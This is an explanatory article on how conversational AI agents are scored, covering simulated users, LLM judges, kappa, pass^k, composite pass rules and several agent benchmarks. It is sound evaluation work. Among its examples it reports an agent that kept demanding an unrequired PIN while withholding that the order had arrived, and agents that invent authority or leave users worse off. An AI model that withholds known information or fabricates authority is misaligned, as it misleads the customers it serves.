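# Pass/Fail Verdicts and Graded Scores in the Evaluation of Conversational Agents

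## What does a pass/fail verdict on a conversation record?

A conversational agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with or for a person over several turns of dialogue. Typical jobs are changing a flight, refunding an order or finding out why a phone has no signal. Many agents can also call tools to look up and change records in a company's database during the conversation. Developers usually test an agent on a fixed set of conversations before they release it and whenever they change it. Each conversation gets a pass or fail verdict, and the share that pass is the agent's success rate.

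A support conversation can include thirty turns and a dozen database calls, and a pass/fail verdict reduces all of it to a single yes or no. The meaning of that verdict depends on how the testers ran the conversation and on who or what judged it.

### Running and judging a test conversation

Testers usually rely on a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer according to a written goal and often a persona. Hiring people to play the customer is slow, expensive and inconsistent from one person to the next, according to *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026). Replaying the customer's half of an old conversation fails once the agent asks a different question from the one in the transcript, because a recorded "yes" or "that one" no longer makes sense. For its phone-support tests, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025)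 has an easy persona, a patient 41-year-old office administrator who handles ordinary phone functions without trouble, and a hard one, a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered quickly and volunteers no information.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes the procedure for a benchmark (a fixed, published set of test tasks) of 555 business conversations. The test software first resets an artificial company database to a known starting state. The simulated user then makes a request, and the agent replies and can call tools. The simulated user sees only the agent's replies, not the tool calls or the database, and writes its next message based on those replies and its private goal. The agent cannot see that goal or the conditions for a pass. The conversation ends when the simulated user emits a stop marker, or after 30 turns or 1,200 seconds. A conversation that reaches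 either limit without a resolution is a timeout.

In one run that timed out, a simulated customer asked for the status of an order. The agent asked for a PIN, which the task did not require, and the customer made one up. The agent submitted the invented PIN 18 times, and the database rejected it each time. During this loop the agent also looked up the order and found that it had arrived, but it never told the customer and kept asking for credentials until the 600-second limit ended the run.

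The simulated user is partly at fault there, and such errors are common. Barres and colleagues had annotators review conversations in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, played the customer. The annotators found errors by the simulated user in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of phone-support ones. Most were harmless, but in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively, the error made the task impossible to complete, so a fail in those conversations is not evidence against the agent. Newer models may well play the customer better, but a verdict always applies to an agent paired with a particular simulated user under particular limits.

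After a conversation, testers have a transcript and a final database state, and the two can conflict. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) gives the example of an agent that tells the customer the flight is booked, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The most direct verdict therefore comes from a program that compares the final database with the state a correct conversation would have produced, as in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). This check is fast, inexpensive and repeatable, but it misses anything that doesn't affect the database, which usually includes misleading replies.

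A list of assertions, each either true or false of the finished conversation, records more. For a refund request, Anthropic suggests checking that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than 100, that the conversation took at most ten turns, and that the agent showed empathy. A program can check most of these, but a reader has to judge whether the agent showed empathy.

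That reader is often an LLM judge, a language model that scores the conversation against written criteria. It can handle free-form text, but its answers can vary from one run to the next, and Anthropic recommends calibrating it against human judgments. Banerjee and colleagues give their judge only the customer's instruction and the agent's visible replies, require it to quote the passage behind each yes-or-no decision, and don't let it overrule a database check.

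Human raters are slow and expensive, so testers mostly use them to check the judge. For *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a benchmark of complaint handling, three people rated 200 dialogues on a five-point scale for the fairness of the agent's treatment of the customer, the procedure it followed and the outcome. The team then compared how five candidate judges ranked the dialogues with how the human raters did, measured how close the judges' scores were to the human ones, and chose GPT-5.

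Ratings of that kind are graded scores, which have more than two levels. The fraction of steps completed is also a graded score. A failure category, by contrast, labels how or why a conversation failed without implying a ranking. Testers used such labels long before language models. In *Dialogos* (1996), Albesano, Baggia and colleagues sorted 1,363 calls to an Italian train-timetable service into full successes, successes in which the system fell back on a default date or time, system failures, and failures they attributed to an uncooperative caller. The two kinds of success together made up 71.7% of all calls, or 84.4% if the caller failures are left out.

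### Agreement corrected for chance

A second rater might have given a different verdict, whatever produced the first. For *TurnFlow* (2026), another benchmark of multi-turn agents, human evaluators reviewed 50 sampled judgments and agreed with the automatic verdicts 88% to 90% of the time. Raw agreement is hard to interpret because some of it can occur by chance. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. If nearly every conversation passes, two raters who pass nearly everything without reading it will still agree on almost every verdict.

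Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

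Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example in which two obstetricians each classify the same 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. One calls 6 abnormal (30%) and the other 9 (45%). They agree on 17 traces, 6 abnormal and 11 normal, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.85. By chance, both would say "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 of cases and "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. This means the obstetricians disagreed about 31% as often as expected by chance.

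By the same arithmetic, 88% agreement can give very different values of kappa, depending on how many conversations the raters pass. If both raters pass half of the conversations, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.76. If both pass nine in ten, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.33. Some statisticians argue, with some justification, that kappa is too severe when one of the two answers is rare. But a reader who sees only the 88% can't tell which of these cases applies without knowing how many conversations passed.

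### Two agents that each pass 60 conversations

Even when raters agree well on the verdicts, it remains to be settled what the total means. Suppose two hypothetical agents, A and B, each hold 100 simulated support conversations and pass 60, and every verdict is correct. Their failures divide as follows.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 60 | 60 |
| Timeout | 34 | 5 |
| Insufficient help | 4 | 10 |
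| Harmful intervention | 2 | 25 |

Insufficient help means the conversation ended normally but the agent did too little to meet the goal. For example, it might have explained the refund policy to a customer who was entitled to a refund without issuing the refund. A harmful intervention is an action or reply that leaves the user worse off, such as cancelling the wrong order.

Both success rates are 60% because the calculation uses only the number of passes. The 40 failures could be divided among the three categories in 861 ways, and the rate would be 60% in every case. If a new version of agent A had twenty fewer timeouts and twenty more harmful interventions, its success rate would still be 60%.

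This difference largely determines how developers would repair each agent. Agent A rarely does damage but often fails to finish. Its developers would look for loops and needless questions, and would probably let it act sooner. They might also rerun the 34 timeouts with a higher turn limit, since some of those conversations could have been a few turns from success. Agent B finishes, but it leaves the customer worse off in a quarter of its conversations. It needs to confirm before it changes a record, check the policy, and hand doubtful cases to a person. Each remedy would make the other agent worse, because extra confirmation would push more of A's conversations past the turn limit and quicker action would remove what little checking B does.

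Such exact ties occur in real results. In the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, three systems passed exactly 451 of the 555 tasks, and two others tied at 64.32%. Of those two, GPT-4.1 Nano passed 81% of retail tasks and 32% of customer-support tasks, while Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B passed 74% and 42%. The parallel with A and B is only partial, because these figures are broken down by kind of task rather than kind of failure. Still, a company choosing a customer-support agent would not want to treat the two as equal.

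### The train-timetable comparison of 1995

The example of agents A and B is artificial because their success rates match exactly. In a much older comparison, the rates differed but still did not settle which agent was better. *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* (Danieli and Gerbino, 1995) reports two trials of a telephone service for Italian train times, built at the CSELT laboratory in Turin. The service ran with two different dialogue managers, D1 and D2, and the same speech recogniser. In the first trial the system correctly understood only about half of what callers said, so performance depended heavily on how each dialogue manager handled mistakes.

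D1 asked callers explicitly to confirm what it had understood. When a caller asked for a train from Torino and the recogniser returned "Trento", D1 asked whether the caller wanted to go from Trento to Milano, yes or no. After a "no", it went through the details one by one. D2 confirmed implicitly, by including what it had understood in its next question. It might ask a caller who had said "Milano" what time they wanted to leave from Merano, and the caller had to notice the error and object.

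The first trial had twenty participants who had never used a computerised telephone service, and the second had fifteen members of the laboratory's staff. Every participant called both versions. Two experts evaluated the dialogues from the logs.

| Trial and version | Transaction success | Average turns | Average time | Share of turns spent on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, D1 | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s | 10.0% |
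| First, D2 | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s | 27.0% |
| Second, D1 | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s | 9.5% |
| Second, D2 | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s | 15.0% |

Transaction success, an early form of the success rate, measures whether the caller got the information they wanted, provided the database held it. D1 did clearly better than D2 on this measure in both trials, but its dialogues took nearly twice as many turns. Danieli and Gerbino point out that confirmation was only part of the reason. D1 also answered questions about fares and on-board services that D2 did not handle, and it kept going when recognition failed. D2 gave up after three requests for repetition and referred the caller to a human operator, so some of its dialogues were shorter because it abandoned them.

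Dividing the average call time by the success rate gives the telephone time spent per successful call. In the first trial, this was about 6.8 minutes for D1 and 6.5 for D2. In the second, it was 5.3 minutes for D1 and 3.6 for D2, so D2 took much less time per successful call even though it had the lower success rate.

Length alone is also an unreliable guide, because a long conversation can be thorough or stuck. Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues spent years placing voice assistants in the homes of older adults and at first counted more interaction as more success, as they recount in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, a paper for a conference in January 2027. In a trial of medication reminders, about 38% of the interactions came from breakdowns, with people repeating or rephrasing things the assistant had failed to take in.

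Two years after the Turin paper, *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems* used its unresolved comparison of D1 and D2 as an example. Danieli and Gerbino had been unable to determine whether D1's success or D2's efficiency mattered more, and Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed a method called PARADISE for weighing the two. The trial measurements alone could not settle the question, because the answer depends on how bad a failed call is for a traveller compared with two more minutes on the phone.

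## Why do many evaluators prefer a yes-or-no verdict?

Many professional testers of conversational agents choose a yes-or-no question, partly for convenience. A tester who asks only whether the caller got the right train time, for example, does not have to weigh failed calls against extra minutes on the phone.

### The argument against five-point ratings

Hamel Husain, who advises companies on testing AI products, argues in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) that the extra levels of a 1-to-5 scale cause more problems than they solve. Engineers often choose such a scale because five levels seem to carry more information than two and should reveal gradual improvement. But annotators disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, so they rate the same conversation differently. When unsure, they also tend to pick a middle value, so a 3 may mean either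 that the conversation was mediocre or that the rater avoided a hard decision. A yes-or-no label has no middle value, so an unsure rater has to work out what the agent should have achieved in order to decide. Husain adds that 1-to-5 ratings need larger samples to show a real difference between two versions, though he offers no data for this.

He also complains that nobody knows what to do with a 3. In *AI Evals*, a guide based on questions from students he taught with the researcher Shreya Shankar, he describes a dashboard on which a combined score rises from 3.2 to 3.7 in a week. The team is pleased but doesn't know what improved for users. Half the conversations might have gained one point each, or one in eight might have gone from 1 to 5. A success rate that rises from 60% to 70% is easier to interpret, because it means ten more conversations in every hundred ended as they should.

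Teams that follow this advice can still measure gradual progress. Husain suggests that, instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5, they list the facts a good answer must contain and check each one, which gives a graded score such as four out of five. His objection to having raters use a vague scale therefore still allows graded scores that come from counting clear decisions.

For conversations of many turns, Husain's *Multi-Turn Chat Evals* recommends asking only whether the conversation achieved its intended outcome, rather than scoring twelve aspects of the interaction. His example is Windy, an assistant from the company Windmill that collects feedback about colleagues over Slack. In a simplified exchange, Windy asks a user how it was to work with Sarah on a planning document. The user has no feedback, so Windy says that is no problem and ends the chat. Husain fails the conversation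 because Windy asked at the wrong moment, didn't try to find out why the user had nothing to say, and produced nothing of value. The same exchange might have scored well on a scale for politeness or clarity.

The practitioner Eugene Yan also recommends pass/fail or win/lose labels in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*. None of this advice is based on a controlled comparison of binary labels and graded scores. The evidence is practitioner opinion, and Husain and Shankar call their own guide "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

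The line between pass and fail can be as subjective as the line between a 3 and a 4. In one sample verdict in Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, an assistant passes because it cancelled a customer's flight as asked, even though the accompanying note calls its failure to ask for confirmation a critical oversight. In another, an assistant fails partly because it showed no empathy when it told a user with a login problem to reset the password. A different expert could reasonably reverse both verdicts.

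To make verdicts consistent, Husain recommends putting one person in charge of the standard, such as the customer service director for a support chatbot. The verdicts are then consistent only with that person's opinion. Anthropic proposes a stricter test, which accepts a task only if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it. Otherwise, the testers should rewrite the task, because its ambiguity will add noise to the success rate.

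Raters also don't usually have a finished definition of success before they begin. Husain and Shankar advise against writing detailed criteria before reading any conversations. In their example, a support agent passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer might notice only after reading several of these conversations that the process frustrates customers, and then decide that following the policy is not enough. When people say that a binary choice forces clarity, they mean this gradual process, in which each hard case makes the rater state the rule and sometimes revise it.

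### τ-bench and the final state of the database

If a task has only one correct result, a program can give the verdict without a rater. Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, their 2024 benchmark of retail and airline support, around such tasks. In one retail task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the one correct result is that the agent returns the bottle and mentions both savings, 54.04 and 41.64, in its replies.

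The program gives the conversation a reward r:

r = r_action × r_output

The reward is the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, which the program checks by searching the text for the figures, and 0 otherwise. An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions 41.64 therefore gets 0, the same as an agent that does nothing.

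The agent can reach the result by any route. It can look up records in any order and phrase its questions as it likes, and the customer can explain the request differently each time. To allow this freedom, Yao and colleagues had to revise each task's instructions over repeated trial runs until they found no remaining ambiguity about the outcome. They also ran an agent more than 40 times on each retail task and checked the tasks with low success rates for mistakes in the instructions.

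The τ-bench paper concedes that a reward of 1 does not guarantee a good conversation. An agent might break the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, yet still leave the database in the correct state. Husain's expert knowingly passed the unconfirmed flight cancellation, whereas the τ-bench program cannot detect such a lapse.

### The chance of passing every time

An agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time, when the customer words the request differently. For a company that handles thousands of similar requests, consistency matters as much as the average success rate. Yao and colleagues therefore ran tasks repeatedly and introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k trials of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. An older measure from code generation, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds.

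If an agent passes a particular task with probability p, and the trials are independent, it passes k times in a row with probability pᵏ. Testers don't know p, only that the agent succeeded in c of n trials, and using c/n in place of p gives a result that is too high on average. For example, an agent that passes a task half the time has a 0.25 chance of passing twice in a row. If testers run the task twice, they will see two passes a quarter of the time, one pass half the time and no passes a quarter of the time. Squaring c/n gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.375.

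The solution is to count groups of trials. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Of these groups, C(c, k) contain only successes. The estimate is

pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent passes three of four trials on a task, three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only passes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 0.50. This estimate is unbiased. If the agent passes each trial independently with probability p, any group of k trials consists entirely of passes with probability pᵏ, so the average over all groups has expected value pᵏ.

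Two hypothetical agents, C and D, both succeed in 80% of trials. Agent C has an 80% chance of success on every task. Agent D always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest.

| Measure | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (pass^1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| pass^8 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

If each task were run once, both agents would have a success rate of about 80%, and an evaluator couldn't tell them apart. Two runs per task are enough to start distinguishing them, because subtracting the square of the success rate from pass^2 gives the variance of the success rates across tasks, which measures how much the tasks differ for that agent. This is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0 for C and 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16 for D. A company using D could find out which requests it always fails and send those to its staff, but with C, any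 request has a one-in-five chance of failing. Repeated verdicts therefore recover some of the information that a single verdict loses, without requiring finer judgments from raters.

Real agents fall between C and D. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so passes three in a row about 42% of the time, but this arithmetic holds only if every task is equally hard for the agent, as for C. In the τ-bench retail tests, GPT-4o, the best model in that 2024 comparison, averaged about 61% and had a pass^8 just under 25%. The drop is a sign of inconsistency, as Yao and colleagues say, but a 61% chance on every task would have given a pass^8 of about 2%. The actual figure was more than ten times as high, which means that GPT-4o passed a fair number of the tasks almost every time.

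A low pass^k can also be partly due to the simulated customer. τ-bench set the agent's model to its least random setting but let the simulated customer's replies vary, so much of the variation between trials probably began with the customer's wording. This is reasonable to test, since real customers vary too, but each extra trial also gives the simulated customer another chance to make a mistake. If the mistakes that spoiled 12% of retail conversations in the later τ²-Bench occurred at random, a flawless agent would have a success rate of 88% and a pass^8 of only 36%.

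### Exact changes in E-Bench

A more recent test, *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), has no simulated user. It gave agents 323 written requests involving simulated versions of three Tencent products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Because there is no conversation, the results are evidence about the verdict and tool use, but not about dialogue. The agent has to find information through the product's tools and then change the database, by 25 rows on average and up to 221. A trial succeeds only if the changes exactly match the correct ones, with no partial credit.

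The team ran every task three times for each model, starting each trial from a fresh copy of the database.

| Model | Average success | At least one of three (pass@3) | All three (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 83.0% | 57.6% |
| Opus-4.8 | 68.8% | 84.3% | 50.8% |
| Grok-4.5 | 66.1% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 53.6% | 17.3% |

The gap between the last two columns is the share of tasks that a model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. It was 29% for Kimi-K3, the best of the eleven models in the main comparison. No customer was there to word the request differently, so this inconsistency came from the agent. The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Opus-4.8 had a higher average than Grok-4.5, but Grok-4.5 passed more tasks in all three attempts. Every model improved when Zheng and colleagues let the agents write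 and run code. Opus-4.8 then averaged 81%, but its pass^3 was still below 70%.

Requiring an exact match makes sense for software that edits live records, where a half-finished change can be worse than none, as when a meeting appears in the calendars of only half its participants. It makes less sense when a user asks an agent to add every unavailable song in their favourites to a playlist. If the agent finds 79 of 80 songs, most people would call the job nearly done, but E-Bench records the same failure as for an empty playlist. Whether all-or-nothing scoring is fair therefore depends on what an incomplete result is worth to the user, which the database comparison cannot measure.

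### Highly rated conversations with failed plans

The most direct evidence against relying on ratings comes from *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applied both a rating and a strict check to the same conversations. Pairs of agents had to settle everyday matters, such as splitting a bill or finding a time to meet, and each agent had information the other could not see. After talking, each agent independently filled in a form recording the plan it believed they had agreed.

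In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client presentation. Leo may present only if Maya cannot attend, and only Maya knows whether she can. If she can attend and only wants someone to review her slides, "Don't worry, I'll take over" is a kind reply but the wrong plan. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, in this case Maya's availability, and no plan is correct in both. An agent that always makes the same generous offer therefore fails at least one of them.

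A conversation has to pass two checks to count as a success. For the check called Feasibility, a program compares the two forms and tests whether the plan satisfies both participants' private conditions. It also tests whether the agents reached the right kind of outcome, since in some scenarios the correct result is to decline or to refer the request to someone with authority. For the check called Integrity, an LLM judge reads the conversation and the forms and looks for four specific faults:

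- a factual error that nobody corrects, such as authority that an agent has made up
- repeated exchanges without progress
- a form that contradicts what the agents said
- text from the form's template leaking into the conversation

The judge has to quote evidence for each fault it reports.

The same judge model also rated each conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the tested agent achieved its goal, using a scale from SOTOPIA, an earlier benchmark of role-played social situations. Across thirteen models, 2,806 conversations scored 8 or higher, and 1,010 of these (36%) failed at least one of the two checks. This share ranged from 17% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 70% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

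Of the conversations rated 8 or more, 36% failed, only slightly below the overall failure rate of 40%. Nine out of ten conversations received such a rating, so it could not have separated good from bad very well. Lower ratings were more informative, since 72% of the conversations that received them failed.

The two measures also ranked some models differently. GPT-5.6 Luna had a higher average rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.61 against 9.54, but passed both checks in only 52% of conversations, against 82.5% for Gemini. These two models are the most extreme cases. Across all thirteen models, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order, so the ratings were still informative. But they separated the models much less clearly than the success rates did. Twelve of the thirteen average ratings lay between 9.12 and 9.75, while the same models' success rates ran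 from 50% to 82.5%.

The ratings missed the failures largely because they measured something else. The goal rating concerns one participant's success, and a plan can sound good for Leo while breaking one of Maya's conditions. A judge rating how a conversation went also doesn't have to compare the two forms or check the plan against every private condition. Even when the fault was in the conversation itself, a judge asked a general question could miss it. The judge that gave the high ratings found errors in many of the same conversations when given a list of specific faults to look for.

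This supports Husain's preference for clear, separate decisions, but it does not isolate the effect of a yes-or-no answer, because Kang and colleagues changed both the form of the score and the evidence behind it. A yes-or-no question about whether the conversation went well might have missed the same bad plans, and a graded score that counted how many private conditions each plan met would have caught many of them.

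The exact size of the gap also depends on the Integrity judge. When the team had a second model, Kimi-K3, repeat 240 of the Integrity decisions on outputs from Qwen3-8B and versions trained from it, the two judges agreed on 90%, with a kappa of 0.78. In all 24 disagreements, Kimi-K3 passed what the original judge had failed, so a more lenient judge would have produced a figure below 36%. Two human experts who reviewed 48 dialogues agreed with the program's Feasibility decisions every time and with the judge's Integrity decisions 82% of the time. Gemini still leads Luna on Feasibility alone, by 87% to 74%, so the reversal between those two does not depend on the judge.

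### Finding out why a conversation failed

Even a correct verdict doesn't explain why an agent failed, and neither does repeating the test. Agents A and B differ, but they could have the same pass^k for every k. Advocates of the verdict know this, and Husain tells reviewers to write an explanation beside each pass or fail, detailed enough for a new employee to understand. For long conversations, he and Shankar recommend noting the first thing that went wrong, since later errors often follow from it. If a shopping assistant gives the wrong return policy in its fourth reply, they suggest asking about that policy alone in a fresh conversation. Another wrong answer would mean that the earlier turns did not cause the error.

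Kang and colleagues likewise report a strict pass-or-fail verdict, but they trained their own agent on a graded reward. It gave 0.8 for Feasibility and 0.2 for Integrity, so a conversation that passed only one check still received part of the reward.

Yao and colleagues had to read the τ-bench transcripts to learn what caused the failures. In one run of the 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o failed 40. Four of the failures came from typos or ambiguities in the instructions to the simulated user. In 55% of the other 36, the agent gave the customer wrong or incomplete information or entered a wrong detail in an otherwise suitable action, such as choosing the wrong lamp for an exchange. In 25%, it chose the wrong kind of action, often because it overlooked a rule. In most of the rest, it completed only part of the request. For example, one customer wanted a wrong address corrected on all their orders,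 and the agent stopped after checking one.

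## How are several conditions combined into one verdict?

A rule more lenient than τ-bench's could have passed the conversation in which GPT-4o checked only one of the customer's orders. A composite condition is a rule that combines several conditions into one verdict, and most take one of four forms.

### Four rules for one conversation

Take an invented support conversation. A customer wants a refund for a cracked kettle and a corrected delivery address on a second order. The agent does both, gets its facts right and finishes in eight turns, but it never checks who the customer is. The testers have five conditions, each worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't:

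- Identity (I): the agent verified the customer before changing anything. Value: 0
- Refund (R): the agent refunded the kettle. Value: 1
- Address (A): the agent corrected the address. Value: 1
- Facts (F): everything the agent told the customer was true. Value: 1
- Length (L): the conversation took at most ten turns. Value: 1

The strictest rule requires every condition (AND), so the verdict V is the product of all five values:

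V = I × R × A × F × L = 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0

The conversation fails. The τ-bench reward has the same form, with two factors.

Under an OR rule, any one condition is enough. Applied to the customer's two requests, it gives

V = 1 − (1 − R) × (1 − A) = 1 − 0 × 0 = 1

The conversation passes, and it would fail only if the agent had done neither thing.

A gate is a condition that must hold before anything else can count as success. With the identity check as a gate and the two requests as alternatives behind it, the verdict is a fail:

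V = I × [1 − (1 − R) × (1 − A)] = 0 × 1 = 0

The last form adds up the values with weights and compares the total with a threshold, here 0.75:

S = 0.2I + 0.3R + 0.3A + 0.1F + 0.1L = 0.8, and V = 1 because S ≥ 0.75

Now suppose the agent had verified the customer and refunded the kettle but forgotten the address.

| Rule | No identity check, both requests done | Identity checked, address forgotten |
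|---|---|---|
| All five conditions | Fail | Fail |
| Either request | Pass | Pass |
| Identity check, then either request | Fail | Pass |
| Weighted score of at least 0.75 | Pass (0.80) | Fail (0.70) |

The gate and the weighted score each pass the version that the other fails. The weighted score lets good work elsewhere make up for the missing identity check, which a bank would probably not accept. The gate prevents this but passes a half-finished job.

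A weighted score can reproduce the other three rules with suitable numbers. A threshold of 1 requires every condition, and a threshold no higher than the smallest weight requires only one. Weights of 0.6 for identity and 0.2 for each request, with a threshold of 0.8, give the same verdicts as the gate. The rules therefore differ in which shortfalls an agent can make up for elsewhere, and testers should decide that before choosing weights.

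### The arithmetic of requiring everything

The probabilities of independent conditions multiply, like those of the repeated trials in pass^k. For n conditions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

P(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an agent meets each of five independent conditions in 95% of conversations, it meets all five in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of them. The pass rate falls to 60% with ten such conditions and 36% with twenty.

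Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. Suppose a conversation is flawless, but an LLM judge wrongly fails each of five conditions 5% of the time. The conversation then has a 23% chance of failing. Reducing that to 5% would require a judge that wrongly fails each condition only about 1% of the time.

Wrong passes are much less common under AND. A conversation with one real fault passes only if the judge overlooks that fault and clears the other four conditions. If the judge is wrong about each condition 5% of the time, the chance of this is 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 4%. OR is more prone to wrong passes. If none of five alternatives holds and the judge wrongly accepts each one 5% of the time, the conversation has a 23% chance of passing.

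These calculations assume that the conditions fail independently, which is rarely exactly true. All five would hold in 95% of conversations if they always failed together, and in 75% if no two ever failed in the same conversation. The 77% expected under independence is close to the bottom of that range, so an agent whose failures cluster can do much better than multiplying the rates would predict.

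Failures usually cluster because some conversations are harder than others. If each condition holds 99% of the time in nine conversations out of ten and 59% in the tenth, the average is still 95%, but all five now hold in 0.9 × 0.99⁵ + 0.1 × 0.59⁵ of conversations, or 86%.

The judge's errors can cluster too. A judge that misreads one message may wrongly fail three conditions because of it, but under AND the verdict is the same as if it had wrongly failed only one. Testers can also have the judge decide each condition three times and take the majority. If the errors are independent, a 5% error rate per decision falls to 0.7%, and a flawless conversation fails 3.6% of the time instead of 23%. Repeating the decision doesn't help if the judge has misunderstood the refund policy, because it will make the same mistake all three times.

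### Medical students with three exams to pass

Examiners also have to combine several results into one verdict when they test people. They call AND a conjunctive rule, OR a disjunctive rule, and a pass mark on a total score a compensatory rule, because a strong result can compensate for a weak one. In *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. They used Douglas and Mislevy's (2010) method for estimating how often a complicated pass rule misclassifies people.

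On any single exam, at most 2% of the competent students would fail through bad luck. When students had to pass all three, the figure rose to 3.5%. Only 2.3% of the students were below the standard, so nearly two thirds of those who failed were competent. The same can happen with a very good agent, because the fewer real faults it has, the larger the share of its fails that come from the judge's errors.

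Heidelberg also let students retake each exam twice, so a student had to pass at least one of three attempts at every exam, which puts an OR inside the AND. Retakes cut wrongful failures to an estimated 0.2% of competent students, but more than half of the students below the standard now passed. These estimates assume that nobody learned anything between attempts, which underestimates students but is roughly right for an unchanged agent. Testers who rerun only the failed conversations and accept any pass make the same tradeoff.

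Examiners often prefer a total score because errors in its parts partly cancel out. Möltner and colleagues quote a testing guide that warns that, under a conjunctive rule, which requires a pass on every exam, the least reliable exam controls the result. In their own analysis, however, the combined verdict on all three exams matched the students' true standing with a kappa of 0.49, about the same as the best single exam.

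The choice of rule can also greatly change how many people pass. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* describes an eight-station test of operating skills taken by thirteen trainee surgeons. Nine reached the overall pass mark, and the same number passed when they also had to pass at least half of the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight stations.

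### Checks in τ²-Bench and VAmoS Bench

Barres and colleagues don't use one fixed rule for every task in τ²-Bench. They have five kinds of check, and each task uses some of them:

- The final database matches the correct one.
- Particular facts hold at the end, such as that the phone has service.
- A written statement about the conversation is true, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause.
- The agent gave the customer the required information.
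- Every expected action appears in the record.

A pass can therefore mean different things on different tasks. An agent that restores the phone's service by an unexpected route would pass a check of the final state but fail a check for the expected actions.

The phone-support tasks use only checks on the final state. A program builds each task by combining several faults, such as airplane mode turned on and roaming turned off, and confirms that the problem persists until every fault is fixed. A customer whose phone has five faults still has no mobile data after the agent fixes four, so requiring every check to pass reflects the customer's situation and isn't just strict marking.

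The success rates of the two models in this comparison, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, fell as tasks required more actions and were close to zero for tasks with more than seven. Much of this drop could occur simply because the chances of getting each action right multiply. An agent that gets each action right 70% of the time would complete 49% of two-action tasks and 6% of eight-action tasks, even if the later actions were no harder.

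*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents on the card-service line of a fictional bank. Each of the 100 scenarios comes with written assertions. An LLM judge checks them against the transcript and the record of tool calls, and a call passes only if every assertion holds. Of the 3,300 calls, 63.1% passed.

Requiring every assertion to pass hardly lowered the pass rate. The judge passed 66% of the individual assertions, and 64% of the calls that received a verdict passed. The two rates are close because 81 scenarios have only one assertion, 17 have two and 2 have three.

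A single assertion can contain several demands. It may require the agent to find the right card, follow the bank's procedure, order the replacement and report the result accurately, all in the right order. The bank's procedure is to offer a freeze before replacing a lost or stolen card. When the caller insisted on a replacement without a freeze, agents passed only 1 call in 33. The number of assertions is therefore a poor measure of how strict a test is. Splitting a long assertion into parts would show which step went wrong, but it would also give the judge more chances to fail a good call by mistake. The team had no human verdicts to compare with the judge's, so the rate of such mistakes is unknown.

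VAmoS Bench also has an unstated gate, that the call must take place. In 57 cases there was no verdict, nearly always because the call never connected, and Meyer and colleagues count these as fails. One agent, which ran entirely on NVIDIA models, left 33 of its 300 calls unanswered. It succeeded on 43% of all its calls and 48% of those it answered. Counting unanswered calls as fails makes sense for a bank, because a customer whose call goes unanswered is as stuck as one whose call fails.

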